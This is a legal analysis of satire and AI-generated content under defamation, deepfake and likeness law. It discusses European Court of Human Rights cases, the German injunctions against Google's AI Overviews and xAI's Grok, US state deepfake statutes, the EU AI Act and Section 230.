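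In *Eon v. France* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights held that a conviction over a placard about the French president violated the right to freedom of expression under article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges treated the placard as satirical political criticism and thought that criminal penalties for it could discourage satire about current events. In *European Court of Human Rights*, a comment on the ruling, Voorhoof (2013) interpreted it to mean that the president should not be overprotected against satirical insults in political debate.

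Eon deceived nobody, since the words were Sarkozy's own and everyone knew where they came from. A clip of a president's cloned voice saying the same thing to a hospital patient would be different, because listeners might mistake it for a recording of a new incident.

*Vereinigung Bildender Künstler* dealt more directly with what an audience believes. In 1998 the Vienna Secession, an artists' association, held a centenary exhibition on artistic freedom. It included *Apocalypse*, a collage by Otto Mühl that showed 34 people, among them Mother Teresa and an Austrian cardinal, in sexual positions. The bodies were painted, but the heads were enlarged newspaper photographs, some with black bars over the eyes. One of the heads was that of Walter Meischberger, a member of parliament for the far-right Freedom Party, whose politicians had strongly criticized Mühl.

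A visitor threw red paint over Meischberger's part of the picture, which made it famous. Meischberger sued under an Austrian law that protects people against harmful uses of their image. The first court thought the painting looked like a comic strip and obviously did not show reality. It accepted that such a picture could still degrade him, but ruled that the association's artistic freedom outweighed his interests. An appeals court disagreed, awarded him 20,000 schillings (about €1,450) and banned the association from exhibiting the painting again.

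The Strasbourg court held by four votes to three that the ban violated article 10. It called the work a caricature with satirical elements and wrote that satire "naturally aims to provoke and agitate," so courts must carefully examine any interference with it. All the Austrian courts had agreed that the painting did not even suggest reality. The Strasbourg court thought the painting was about Meischberger's role as a politician, not his private life, and could be a counterattack on his party. It also considered that he was one of the less famous people depicted, that paint already covered his body, and that the ban had no limit in time or place.

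Only the point about reality resembles the American test, and it did not settle the case. Three judges agreed, or were willing to assume, that the picture was unreal and would still have upheld the ban. Judge Loucaides considered it an insult without a message, not satire. Judges Spielmann and Jebens accepted that it could be satire but thought it attacked Meischberger's dignity, citing the German pig cartoon case. They also objected to the use of his photograph without his consent, and quoted the scholar Eric Barendt, who thought a magazine should not be able to use "a computerized image to portray [a woman] naked" and excuse it as parody.

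A photorealistic AI video version of *Apocalypse* would be much harder to defend. It would lack the crude painted bodies that made everyone agree the scene was unreal, and even for the painting, a single changed vote would have reversed the result. The artist's good intentions would also not help if viewers saw a cropped fragment of the video on their phones instead of a huge canvas in a gallery.

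Sexual content does not automatically defeat a satirist's claim in Strasbourg, however. Voorhoof (2022), in *European Court of Human Rights*, describes a Portuguese blogger convicted over cartoons that used sexist stereotypes about a local politician. The Strasbourg judges unanimously found that the conviction violated his freedom of expression because the cartoons were part of a political debate about the municipality's management.

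The target of a joke can also bring a case, by complaining that his country's courts failed to protect him. Manuel Luís Goucha, one of Portugal's best-known television hosts, had come out as gay in 2008. In December 2009 a late-night comedy show asked its guests to name the best female Portuguese TV host. The choices were three women and Goucha, who was the "correct" answer. He filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult, but a prosecutor dropped it and two courts refused to let it go to trial.

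In *Sousa Goucha v. Portugal* (2016), Goucha relied on article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, including reputation. The Strasbourg judges accepted that confusing someone's sexual orientation with his gender was serious enough to fall under that article, and that the joke did not contribute to any debate of public interest. They still ruled against him unanimously, because the Portuguese courts had taken into account that he was a public figure, that the show was playful and irreverent, that its makers had not meant to attack him, and that a reasonable viewer would not have found the joke defamatory. When national judges have weighed the right factors, the Strasbourg court needs strong reasons to overrule them.

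The Portuguese judges in *Sousa Goucha* asked whether a reasonable viewer would see the joke as an attack on Goucha's honor, even though nobody believed he was really a woman. In *Pring*, the question was whether a reasonable reader would take the story as fact. The Portuguese test gives courts more room to protect someone against a cruel joke that nobody believes, but it also makes the result harder to predict. The maker's intention counts too, so an AI satirist's prompts could help or hurt him in Europe even if he isn't accused of lying.

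Articles 8 and 10 rank equally, so none of these rulings gives satire automatic priority over reputation. The rulings also offer little guidance on deceptive deepfakes, because none of the four cases involved a work meant to pass as real. The German order about Sommer's face is a more useful precedent for such deepfakes.

### Why Google had to answer for its AI summary

German courts have also had to decide cases that involved no humor. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the online shop Verlagshaus24 together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a term Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Ja" (yes) and described the business as known for dubious practices, including luring customers into subscriptions they hadn't knowingly bought and changing its name to avoid being traced. It also advised customers not to pay unjustified bills.

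The shop belongs to a Munich publishing group. Two of the group's companies sued, alleging that the AI had confused them with unrelated businesses. One of the linked sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention either company.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 produced a similar summary, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

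On May 28, 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, the Munich court issued an interim injunction, which gives quick protection without a full trial. It ordered Google to stop making most of these statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a comment on the ruling, Vetrugno (2026) found the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

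Google argued that it was only a search engine showing other people's information. A 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice requires search engines to act only after they learn of an obvious violation, because they cannot check the whole web and people could not use the internet without them. The Munich judges refused to extend this rule to AI Overviews.

LG München I treated the summary as Google's own statement, mainly because it made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court also considered that the software answered the question, organized the material under its own headings and gave advice, rather than just listing pages. Google chose to offer the tool, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court further reasoned that Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone, and that users could find their way around the web without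 summaries.

The judges also worried about leaving victims without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the websites behind the summary, because those sites had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false statement that took some checking to disprove.

Google's lawyers then argued, as OpenAI had in *Walters*, that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that a false statement is not excused just because readers could discover the truth with more research. They compared users to people who read only the front page of a magazine. German law protects the subject of a cover line that makes a complete claim by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The House of Lords took the opposite approach for England in *Charleston*, where it refused to base a claim on people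 who read only the headlines.

The summary was self-contained and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. They could open an explanatory box only through a menu icon. The judges added that a summary would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link.

Google could invoke freedom of expression even though it is a foreign company, but this did not help it much. The judges classified the claim about dubious practices as an opinion with a factual core. They gave it little weight because an algorithm rather than a person had formed it. The summary was mainly a commercial service and at most secondarily a contribution to public debate. The claim also rested on a false link to other businesses. English law may reach a similar result through the limits of its honest-opinion defense.

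This reasoning does not apply equally to a human satirist who uses AI. The comedian forms his own view of Calder and uses software to express it. A court that discounted the clip merely because a model generated the frames would be confusing the tool with the speaker.

The publishers lost on the statement that they worked with a particular debt collector. They had not shown it was false, and the judges thought it too harmless to make Google prove it true. Google pays 80 percent of the court costs.

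By the time of the hearing, the original summaries had disappeared, and a newer version warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that came up in a similar context. Google argued that this removed the risk of repetition. The judges disagreed, because Google had not given the publishers a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the same claims again. Correcting an answer may therefore not be enough to end a German case against a developer.

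The judges left open whether a company has to check its AI's statements only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained twice. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) describes the ruling as dismantling a liability shield that Google has had in Germany since the early 2000s. That description is accurate for this court, but other German judges do not have to follow a first-instance decision.

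Google was reviewing the decision in June, according to AI Brief's *German court treats AI Overviews as Google's own liable speech* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's case tracker *Germany* (2026) showed no further step as of July, and it is unclear whether Google has appealed. An appeal in interim proceedings would end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice would rule on AI summaries only if someone brought a full lawsuit.

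### Grok's post about Campact

The Hamburg regional court had reached a similar result eight months earlier in a much shorter order. On August 6, 2025, the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, answered a user with a list of German organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the comment that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly.

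In LG Hamburg (2025), case 324 O 461/25, the judges banned xAI from repeating the claim that Campact accepted state money. They decided on September 23 without an oral hearing, because the post was still online. Accepting state money is not a crime, but in this context the claim damaged Campact's reputation, so xAI had to substantiate it. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing.

The judges saw no reason to think that users discount Grok's posts because an AI writes them. They thought users would give the posts *more* factual weight, because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. They held xAI responsible because it ran the account and had adopted the statements by presenting them there. The order has only a few sentences of reasoning on these points and does not discuss satire. A law firm's case tracker entry, *Campact v. XAI*, listed the case's status as unknown in July 2026.

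General warnings helped OpenAI win in *Walters*, and the judge in *Starbuck* postponed the question. Both German courts held the company responsible and did not accept users' general doubts about AI as an excuse. But neither had to consider a warning as specific as the message telling Riehl that ChatGPT could not open his link. The Munich judges remarked that the summary contained no hint of unreliability, which suggests that a clear warning beside a particular answer might still change how a German court reads it.

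## Checking deepfake statutes and likeness claims for a satire exception

Ruth Calder could lose her defamation suit over the parking-garage clip and still have a claim under another law. Many of the newer statutes on AI media require neither a false statement of fact nor damage to anyone's reputation, so winning under the reasonable-reader test does not defeat a claim under them. The comedian needs an exception for satire, either written into the statute or found by a court in the First Amendment.

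The wording of each statute matters because a clip that is safe under defamation law can still violate a deepfake statute, and vice versa. The test in defamation law is mainly whether viewers would believe the event happened, while the test under several statutes, like France's article 226-8, is whether they would take the recording as authentic.

### California's two election laws

More than half of US states have laws on altered images and voices of candidates, according to a Public Citizen count reported by The Washington Times (2026). California passed two of these laws after Elon Musk shared Christopher Kohls's parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on September 17, 2024, about seven weeks after promising to make such videos illegal.

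AB 2839 applied to the people who post. It prohibited "materially deceptive" recordings or pictures of a candidate doing or saying something she had not, if they were reasonably likely to harm her reputation or her chances of election. Similar rules covered election officials and voting equipment. Content was materially deceptive if a reasonable person would believe it was an authentic record. Satire was exempt only if it carried a notice that it "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." Anyone who received the material could seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it.

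AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive election content and to answer each report within 36 hours. Platforms then had 72 hours to remove content that met the law's definition or, outside the period around an election, to label it as manipulated. Candidates and prosecutors could sue to enforce these duties.

This law exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, but did not define either word. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), written for the challengers, points out that platforms could be sued for removing too little but faced no penalty for removing too much. A comedian's protection would therefore have depended on a moderator who had three days to decide whether a post was a joke and an incentive to decide that it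 was not.

### Why each law fell

Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the laws. *The Babylon Bee*, X, the video site Rumble and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who wanted to repost the Harris video, also brought challenges. Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024. In August 2025 he ruled against both laws, for different reasons.

Judge Mendez struck down AB 2655 under Section 230, reasoning that deciding whether to remove or label a user's post is a publisher's job and that a state cannot make a platform liable for those decisions. His August 20 judgment protected X and Rumble. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service, so he never decided whether it also violated the First Amendment. Spoto (2025) reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* that he took more time to consider AB 2839.

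Judge Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment nine days later. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections, and mentioned the 2024 robocalls, purportedly from President Biden, that urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the polls. But he considered the law viewpoint discrimination because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored those that flattered her. It also went well beyond defamation law, because it required only likely harm and let people sue without having been harmed.

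A law that restricts political speech by its content survives only if nothing less restrictive would work, and Mendez thought several alternatives might. California could have limited the ban to false statements about when, where and how to vote, let only injured candidates sue, or relied on existing claims such as defamation.

California's main argument on parody was that satirists only had to add a label. Kohls already labeled his videos, but the challengers objected to the state dictating the label's wording and size. Judge Mendez agreed that this was compelled speech. He found that the notice would often have filled the whole screen and that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." The state offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez refused because the label rule alone would have applied to jokes while leaving fakes made to deceive unlabeled.

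Mendez also considered the law too vague. A fake of a candidate calling for open borders might win her some votes and lose her others, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm her. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video broke the law, the lawyer took no position.

Mendez thought that a cloned voice makes videos like the Harris ad seem authentic in some respect. Seeming authentic in some respect is a much lower threshold than the one in defamation law, because many viewers could believe that the voice was Harris's and still recognize the ad as a joke.

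The judge's order protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. Another satirist could cite the reasoning, but other judges do not have to follow it. California appealed on September 19, 2025, and the challengers' March 2026 brief to the Ninth Circuit addresses only AB 2655. If the appeals court overturns the Section 230 ruling, the state's promise not to enforce AB 2655 ends and the constitutional claims against that law revive.

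### Minnesota and the missing label

Minnesota's 2023 statute makes it a crime to share a deepfake during set periods before an election, without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. It has no exception for parody. The deepfake must be realistic enough that a reasonable viewer or listener would believe the depicted person really said or did what it shows. A state or local candidate who violates the law forfeits the nomination or office.

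Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, the state's expert declaration on the dangers of deepfakes cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented. The judge struck the declaration.

On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit upheld the trial judge's refusal to block Minnesota's election deepfake law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that Kohls, by labeling his videos as parody, told viewers that the videos could not reasonably be interpreted as stating actual facts. The court concluded that the videos were therefore not deepfakes under the statute and that he had no reason to fear prosecution. The judges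 took the "actual facts" wording from parody case law, so in effect they read the reasonable-reader test into a criminal statute that does not mention satire.

Franson had shared the same footage without a label, which the court considered "arguably proscribed." But she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for, and the court held that this delay justified denying her a preliminary injunction. It did not decide whether the statute is constitutional.

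The decision helps satirists in Minnesota more than it helps people who share their work. Someone who downloads a labeled clip and posts it without the title could commit a crime even though the clip's maker did not. The law covers people who reasonably should have known that the clip was a deepfake, and anyone who shares a joke about a candidate may well hope to influence the vote. Kohls argued that this would discourage people from sharing his work. The court wanted evidence of that effect, and noted that users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

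The Eighth Circuit denied rehearing, and Kohls's lawyers say the case is on hold for possible coordination with a separate challenge by X. The judge in X's case paused its constitutional claims during the Kohls appeal, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). The Section 230 claim also stalled. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X could not show it was likely to break the law because it had no evidence that it ever distributes deepfakes to influence an election.

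### Hawaii's law

Hawaii's Act 191 came closest to copying the reasonable-reader test. It covered election material that was made with AI or other digital tools and would cause a reasonable viewer to believe the depicted person had really said or done what was shown. It applied from February of each election year until the general election. A first offense was a petty misdemeanor. The depicted person or a group representing voters likely to be deceived could sue.

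A disclaimer exempted a work from the ban, but it had to meet strict format requirements. A video had to show the disclaimer throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. An audio clip needed one at the beginning and another at the end. Anyone who altered existing footage also had to cite the original source.

*The Babylon Bee* sued alongside Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels." She did not post them because she would not add the label.

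Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the plaintiffs on January 30, 2026, three days before Hawaii's election deepfake law was due to apply again. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports that she held the act unconstitutional. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) reports that her injunction is permanent and welcomes the ruling as a victory for satire.

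A statute can adopt defamation law's reasonable-viewer test without its other requirements. In a defamation suit, the plaintiff must be the person harmed, and a politician must prove actual malice. Hawaii let people other than the person harmed sue, and it was enough that a speaker recklessly risked "changing the voting behavior of voters," which most political satire is intended to do.

### Whether elections need their own rule

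Supporters of these laws are right that defamation law does not address the whole problem. The New Hampshire robocall did not harm Biden's reputation, since urging people to stay home is not disgraceful. A candidate who loses because of a fake released the weekend before the vote gains little from a verdict two years later. California argued that it was restricting only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. Its expert added that political deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread faster than governments can correct them.

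The challengers' experts replied that deepfakes have small effects compared with false text, and that removing them prevents the public debate that would expose them. California's expert conceded that research on their effects is limited. If the challengers are right about the size of the effect, there is less reason to single out AI, though a small effect could still matter in a close race.

Mendez was persuaded that corrections can work at scale, citing evidence about X's Community Notes and Grok. Grok is an awkward example, because it wrongly identified an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer as real. The better argument against the laws is that officials would enforce them against their own critics, as the quarrel over the Harris video showed. A narrow ban on false information about how to vote avoids most of that danger, because satirists rarely need to give a false election date in a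 realistic fake voice.

### Claims over a face or voice

The right of publicity, which many states recognize, lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. The plaintiff does not have to show that anyone was deceived. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the Ninth Circuit let the game-show hostess Vanna White sue over an advertisement in which a robot in a blond wig and gown stood beside a letter board, although nobody thought the robot was White. The court rejected Samsung's parody defense because it thought the ad's main purpose was to sell video recorders.

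A commercial product can still be protected satire. In *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1996), the Tenth Circuit protected trading cards that caricatured baseball players, including Barry Bonds as "Treasury Bonds." The company sold the cards for profit, but people were buying the jokes themselves. By the same reasoning, the comedian could probably charge for a show that includes the Calder clip, but he should not license it to a rival paving company for an ad.

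California courts also ask whether an artist has transformed the likeness or just reproduced it. In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the state's supreme court protected comic-book villains who resembled two rock musicians but were half worm. Photorealistic AI satire fits this test badly. It usually copies the face and voice exactly and puts the humor in what the person does, which a judge could miss by looking only at the likeness.

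In January 2024, the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued the makers of an hour-long comedy special that imitated his voice. The special opened with a notice that listeners were hearing an impression, not Carlin. That notice would have been strong evidence for the defense in a defamation case, but it did not address the estate's claim that the makers had used his identity and work without permission. The parties settled within months and the makers agreed to take the special down, so the case set no precedent.

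Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extends the state's publicity law to a person's voice, including simulations of it. The act lists satire and parody among its exceptions, but only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use. A satirist who relies on the exception therefore still has to show that the First Amendment protects the use, so the exception adds little protection.

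The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal right over "digital replicas," meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance. It excludes replicas used for "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody," with no label required, but the exclusion does not cover sexually explicit replicas. This exception can give a different result from the reasonable-reader test. A deadpan clip that fooled many viewers could still qualify as satire, while an obvious fake with no humorous or critical point might not.

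Actors and musicians support the bill because a cloned voice can take jobs from them without defaming them. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worry about its takedown system, which would require platforms to remove reported replicas and keep copies from reappearing. Because software that matches copies cannot judge whether a new use is parody, a satirist might have to go to court to use the exclusion. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and it has not become law. They will have to introduce it again if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

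Public figures have an incentive to bring deepfake and likeness claims when a libel suit fails. *Falwell* prevents them from using an emotional distress claim this way, but it did not settle how far the same limit applies to publicity rights.

### When a joke is no answer

A student who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate may be able to defend against a defamation suit by arguing that everyone knew it was fake. That argument gives him almost no defense under the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a "digital forgery," and has no exception for satire.

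If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, which can be psychological. If the person is a minor, an intent to humiliate or degrade is enough. A student who says "it was only a joke" may therefore make matters worse, because such jokes are usually meant to humiliate.

Under the act, an image is a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the person. The test concerns appearance, and the student's picture looks like a photograph of the classmate even to friends who know she never posed. It is unsettled whether a notice printed across the picture would change the result. A message sent with it probably would not, because the message is not part of the image.

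Political satire has a better chance, because the offense involving adults does not cover matters of public concern. In July 2025, the cartoon series *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic AI-made video of Trump walking naked through a desert, with genitals that have eyes and speak. A prosecution would fail, because the video comments on a president and no viewer could mistake the talking genitals for real footage.

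The removal rules are stricter. Since May 2026, platforms have had to take down a reported intimate image within 48 hours, and these rules have no exception for matters of public concern. The act also protects platforms that remove too much in good faith. Trump told Congress before the bill passed that he planned to use it himself. Platforms could remove a nude caricature realistic enough to cause doubt even though publishing it was legal.

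That is a real drawback, but the case for fast removal is much stronger here than in election law. Minnesota legislators heard from Molly Kelly, whose husband's best friend of 20 years had made realistic pornographic images of her. She was six months pregnant and stopped going to work because she did not know where the images were, according to a court filing by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Winning a libel suit would not have relieved that fear. Satirists also rarely need to show a private person naked to make a point.

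Minnesota went further in May 2026 and banned AI "nudification." *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) puts the vote at 197 to 1. The developer xAI sued five days before the ban took effect, and the trial judge refused to block it, partly because the company had waited so long. MPR News reported on October 2 that a federal appeals court had temporarily blocked the law, which does not settle whether it is constitutional (*U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

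### Satire under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates disclosure and leaves reputation to national law. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear "authentic or truthful." The duty does not cover a hobbyist who posts a clip for fun or an illustrator whose AI-made cartoon nobody could take for real.

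If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" satirical, artistic or fictional work, the satirist must still disclose that the work contains AI-made material, but may do so in a way that does not spoil it. For example, a theater could put the notice in the program, and a video maker could put a small mark in the corner. The European rule thus avoids the problem Mendez saw in California's label, which would have filled the screen.

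The word "evidently" limits its value, because an obvious joke qualifies for the lighter duty but hardly needs it, while a deadpan parody may not be evident satire and would then need the ordinary notice. As with article 226-8, complying with the rule would not protect the comedian against a defamation claim.

The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not delay it, but they gave companies with AI generators already on the market until December 2 to meet a separate paragraph's requirement to add machine-readable marks to their output.

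A voluntary code of practice is meant to show how to comply. The European Commission published its first draft in December 2025. The draft proposed a common icon for deepfakes, with letters such as "AI" as a temporary substitute, and advised placing the label less intrusively on evidently satirical works.

### Denmark's right against imitation

In June 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending the Copyright Act to let people object when someone shares a realistic AI-made imitation of their face, voice or other personal characteristics without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, and the government planned for the rules to take effect at the end of March 2026. Under them, Calder would not need to prove that the clip damaged her reputation or that anyone believed it.

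Because the right is so broad, satirists have to rely more on its exception. The proposal exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of people in power. Unlike California's AB 2839, it does not require a label for the exemption to apply. A court would look at the work's main purpose, so a realistic clip mocking Calder's closeness to the paving company could qualify even if some viewers were fooled.

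But the exception does not cover misinformation that poses a serious danger to other people's rights or important interests. So what viewers believe matters again, at least for the most harmful fakes. The clip of Calder mailing herself to Bermuda should be safe. If the comedian released the plausible bribery clip without a label two days before Calder stood for reelection, a judge could accept that he meant it as satire and still rule against him.

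## Deciding who is liable: the user, the developer or the platform

Even with a strong claim over the unlabeled bribery clip, Ruth Calder would have to decide whom to sue. The comedian wrote the prompt, a developer's model generated the parking garage scene, a platform hosts the post, and strangers share it. US courts consider each defendant separately, asking what that defendant communicated to other people and with what degree of fault. A federal statute then shields some of them from liability.

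### What each person publishes

If the comedian generates the clip and shows it to nobody, he has published nothing. Typing an accusation into a prompt normally doesn't count as publication either, because no other person reads it. He publishes the clip when he posts it or sends it to even one friend.

It is less clear whether the developer publishes anything when the model returns the clip to the user. According to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, one user can be a large enough audience to count as publication, but only if the court regards the company as the speaker. A court that saw the model as a typewriter would treat the user as the only author. That comparison fits a prompt that dictates the accusation word for word, but not Frederick Riehl's exchange with ChatGPT, in which he provided a web link and the software produced an accusation of embezzlement.

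A chatbot's answer to Calder herself is not a publication, because she is its subject. Courts also tend to reject claims over statements the plaintiff invited, so her lawyer's questions to a chatbot may produce useful evidence without giving her a new claim.

Under the republication rule, people who repeat a defamatory statement are liable for it, even if they name the source. A newspaper that prints "ChatGPT says Calder took a bribe" has itself accused Calder of bribery. Bookstores and newsstands, however, are liable only if they knew or had reason to know of the defamatory content. Most courts hold that merely linking to an article does not republish it.

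### What Section 230 protects

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, displaces much of the republication rule online. Its central sentence, quoted in Reason, bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider." The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information, so two people can be responsible for the same post.

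In 1995, as a cruel joke, someone posted ads on America Online for T-shirts with slogans mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and asked the company to remove the posts. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the leading decision on hosting, the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the company even though he had complained. Under that rule, a platform that ignores Calder's letters about the clip is not liable to her for defamation. She might do better with a likeness claim, because Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property law, though courts disagree about whether that exception includes state publicity rights.

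Section 230 protects users as well as companies. In *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022), a student hacked a New Hampshire school's website and altered a teacher's page to suggest that she wanted sex with students. Another student tweeted a picture of the page, and others retweeted it. The state's supreme court held that Section 230 barred the teacher's claims against the retweeters.

Someone who shares the Calder clip is still responsible for any words they add, such as "Look what our mayor does at night." Sharers also cannot count on an early dismissal. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes *Frazier v. Chabot*, in which a court found that a defendant accused of republishing an article had not established immunity as a matter of law. The court wrote that a defendant who "contributes to and shapes" content has no immunity, a test Goldman calls "nonsensical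 and illogical."

Other courts use a narrower test and ask whether the defendant materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to a roommate-matching site for questions that made users disclose their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, but allowed it for comments that users wrote freely. The court gave the example of an editor working on a post that says a named person did not steal an artwork. The editor would keep his immunity if he only corrected the spelling, but not if he deleted the word "not", because that deletion creates the libel. Cropping the "PARODY" strip off the Calder clip is a similar edit.

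Choosing or endorsing an accusation is usually not enough to make a platform liable for it. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the Sixth Circuit protected the operator of a gossip site who had selected anonymous posts about a teacher and added his own mocking comments, because other people had written the accusations.

### Whether it covers a model's own words

Most scholars doubt that Section 230 protects a developer whose model invents an accusation, because the statute covers only information from "another" provider. No third party had accused Mark Walters of embezzlement before ChatGPT generated the complaint. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have said that it does not cover generative AI. At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that software goes beyond selecting and arranging other people's content when it composes poetry or polemics.

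Who is liable may differ from one output to the next. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* concluded that immunity depends on the technical details of a system's design. A search tool has a good claim to immunity when it quotes an accusation word for word from a linked page, and a fair claim when it paraphrases the accusation accurately. Grok has almost no claim to immunity for its story about Klay Thompson, because the fans had not accused him of vandalism.

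GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports the opposing argument of Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the industry group Chamber of Progress, that Section 230 should apply because the output depends entirely on the user's instructions. The argument is persuasive if a user types "write a news report that Calder took $10,000 from the paving company," since the model adds only grammar and format, but weak if the user types "Who is Ruth Calder?" and gets the same accusation.

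*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court found Twitter not liable for an algorithm that recommended terrorist content. The article compares such an algorithm to a pipe that carries other people's posts. But *Taamneh* interpreted an antiterrorism law, not Section 230, and the algorithm recommended material that people had already made, whereas a language model writes new sentences.

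Pictures make Miers's argument harder to apply, because a prompt leaves out most of what appears in the image. Suppose the comedian asks for "a funny picture of Calder taking a bribe" and the model returns something that looks like security footage. The comedian made the accusation, but the model added the realism that could lead people to believe it. A picture that nobody could take as fact is not defamatory, so Calder could argue that this realism was the developer's material contribution to the libel. The developer could reply that a camera maker is not responsible for a staged photograph just because it looks real. That reply would be stronger if the comedian had asked for realism.

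Recent rulings give developers little assurance that Section 230 will protect them from liability. In March 2026, a federal court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense in *Bouck v. Meta* because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of ads, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026). Another court accepted Meta's defense that month in *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs had complained about algorithms that amplified ads. The *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost because federal securities law overrode their claims. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the statute to generative AI at the start of a case.

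Neither *Walters* nor the July 2026 ruling in *Starbuck* was decided under the statute, so its application to a chatbot's defamatory answer remains open. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that he expects courts to extend the statute's protection as far as they can. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would have denied AI companies immunity for content their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Even if a developer had no immunity, Calder would still have to prove every element of her claim, including fault.

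### Whether the satire defense passes along the chain

Unlike Section 230, which depends on who supplied the words, the satire defense depends on how an audience would understand them. If no reasonable viewer would take the comedian's post as fact, the defense should protect the developer too, since Calder cannot identify a false statement for which anyone could be liable. It would likewise have protected the printer of the Falwell advertisement. The developer is even less likely to be liable for delivering the clip to the comedian, who asked for a joke and knew what he was getting.

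A joke can rest on an invented fact. Suppose the comedian asks a chatbot for ten jokes about Calder's record, and one reads, "Since her fraud conviction, she only launders money on weekends." Nobody will take the weekend schedule literally, but readers and the comedian may believe she was convicted. Under *Milkovich*, that implied fact can be defamatory. The comedian may lack actual malice because he thought it was true. The developer cannot defend the statement as a joke, because the joke assumes the conviction is real.

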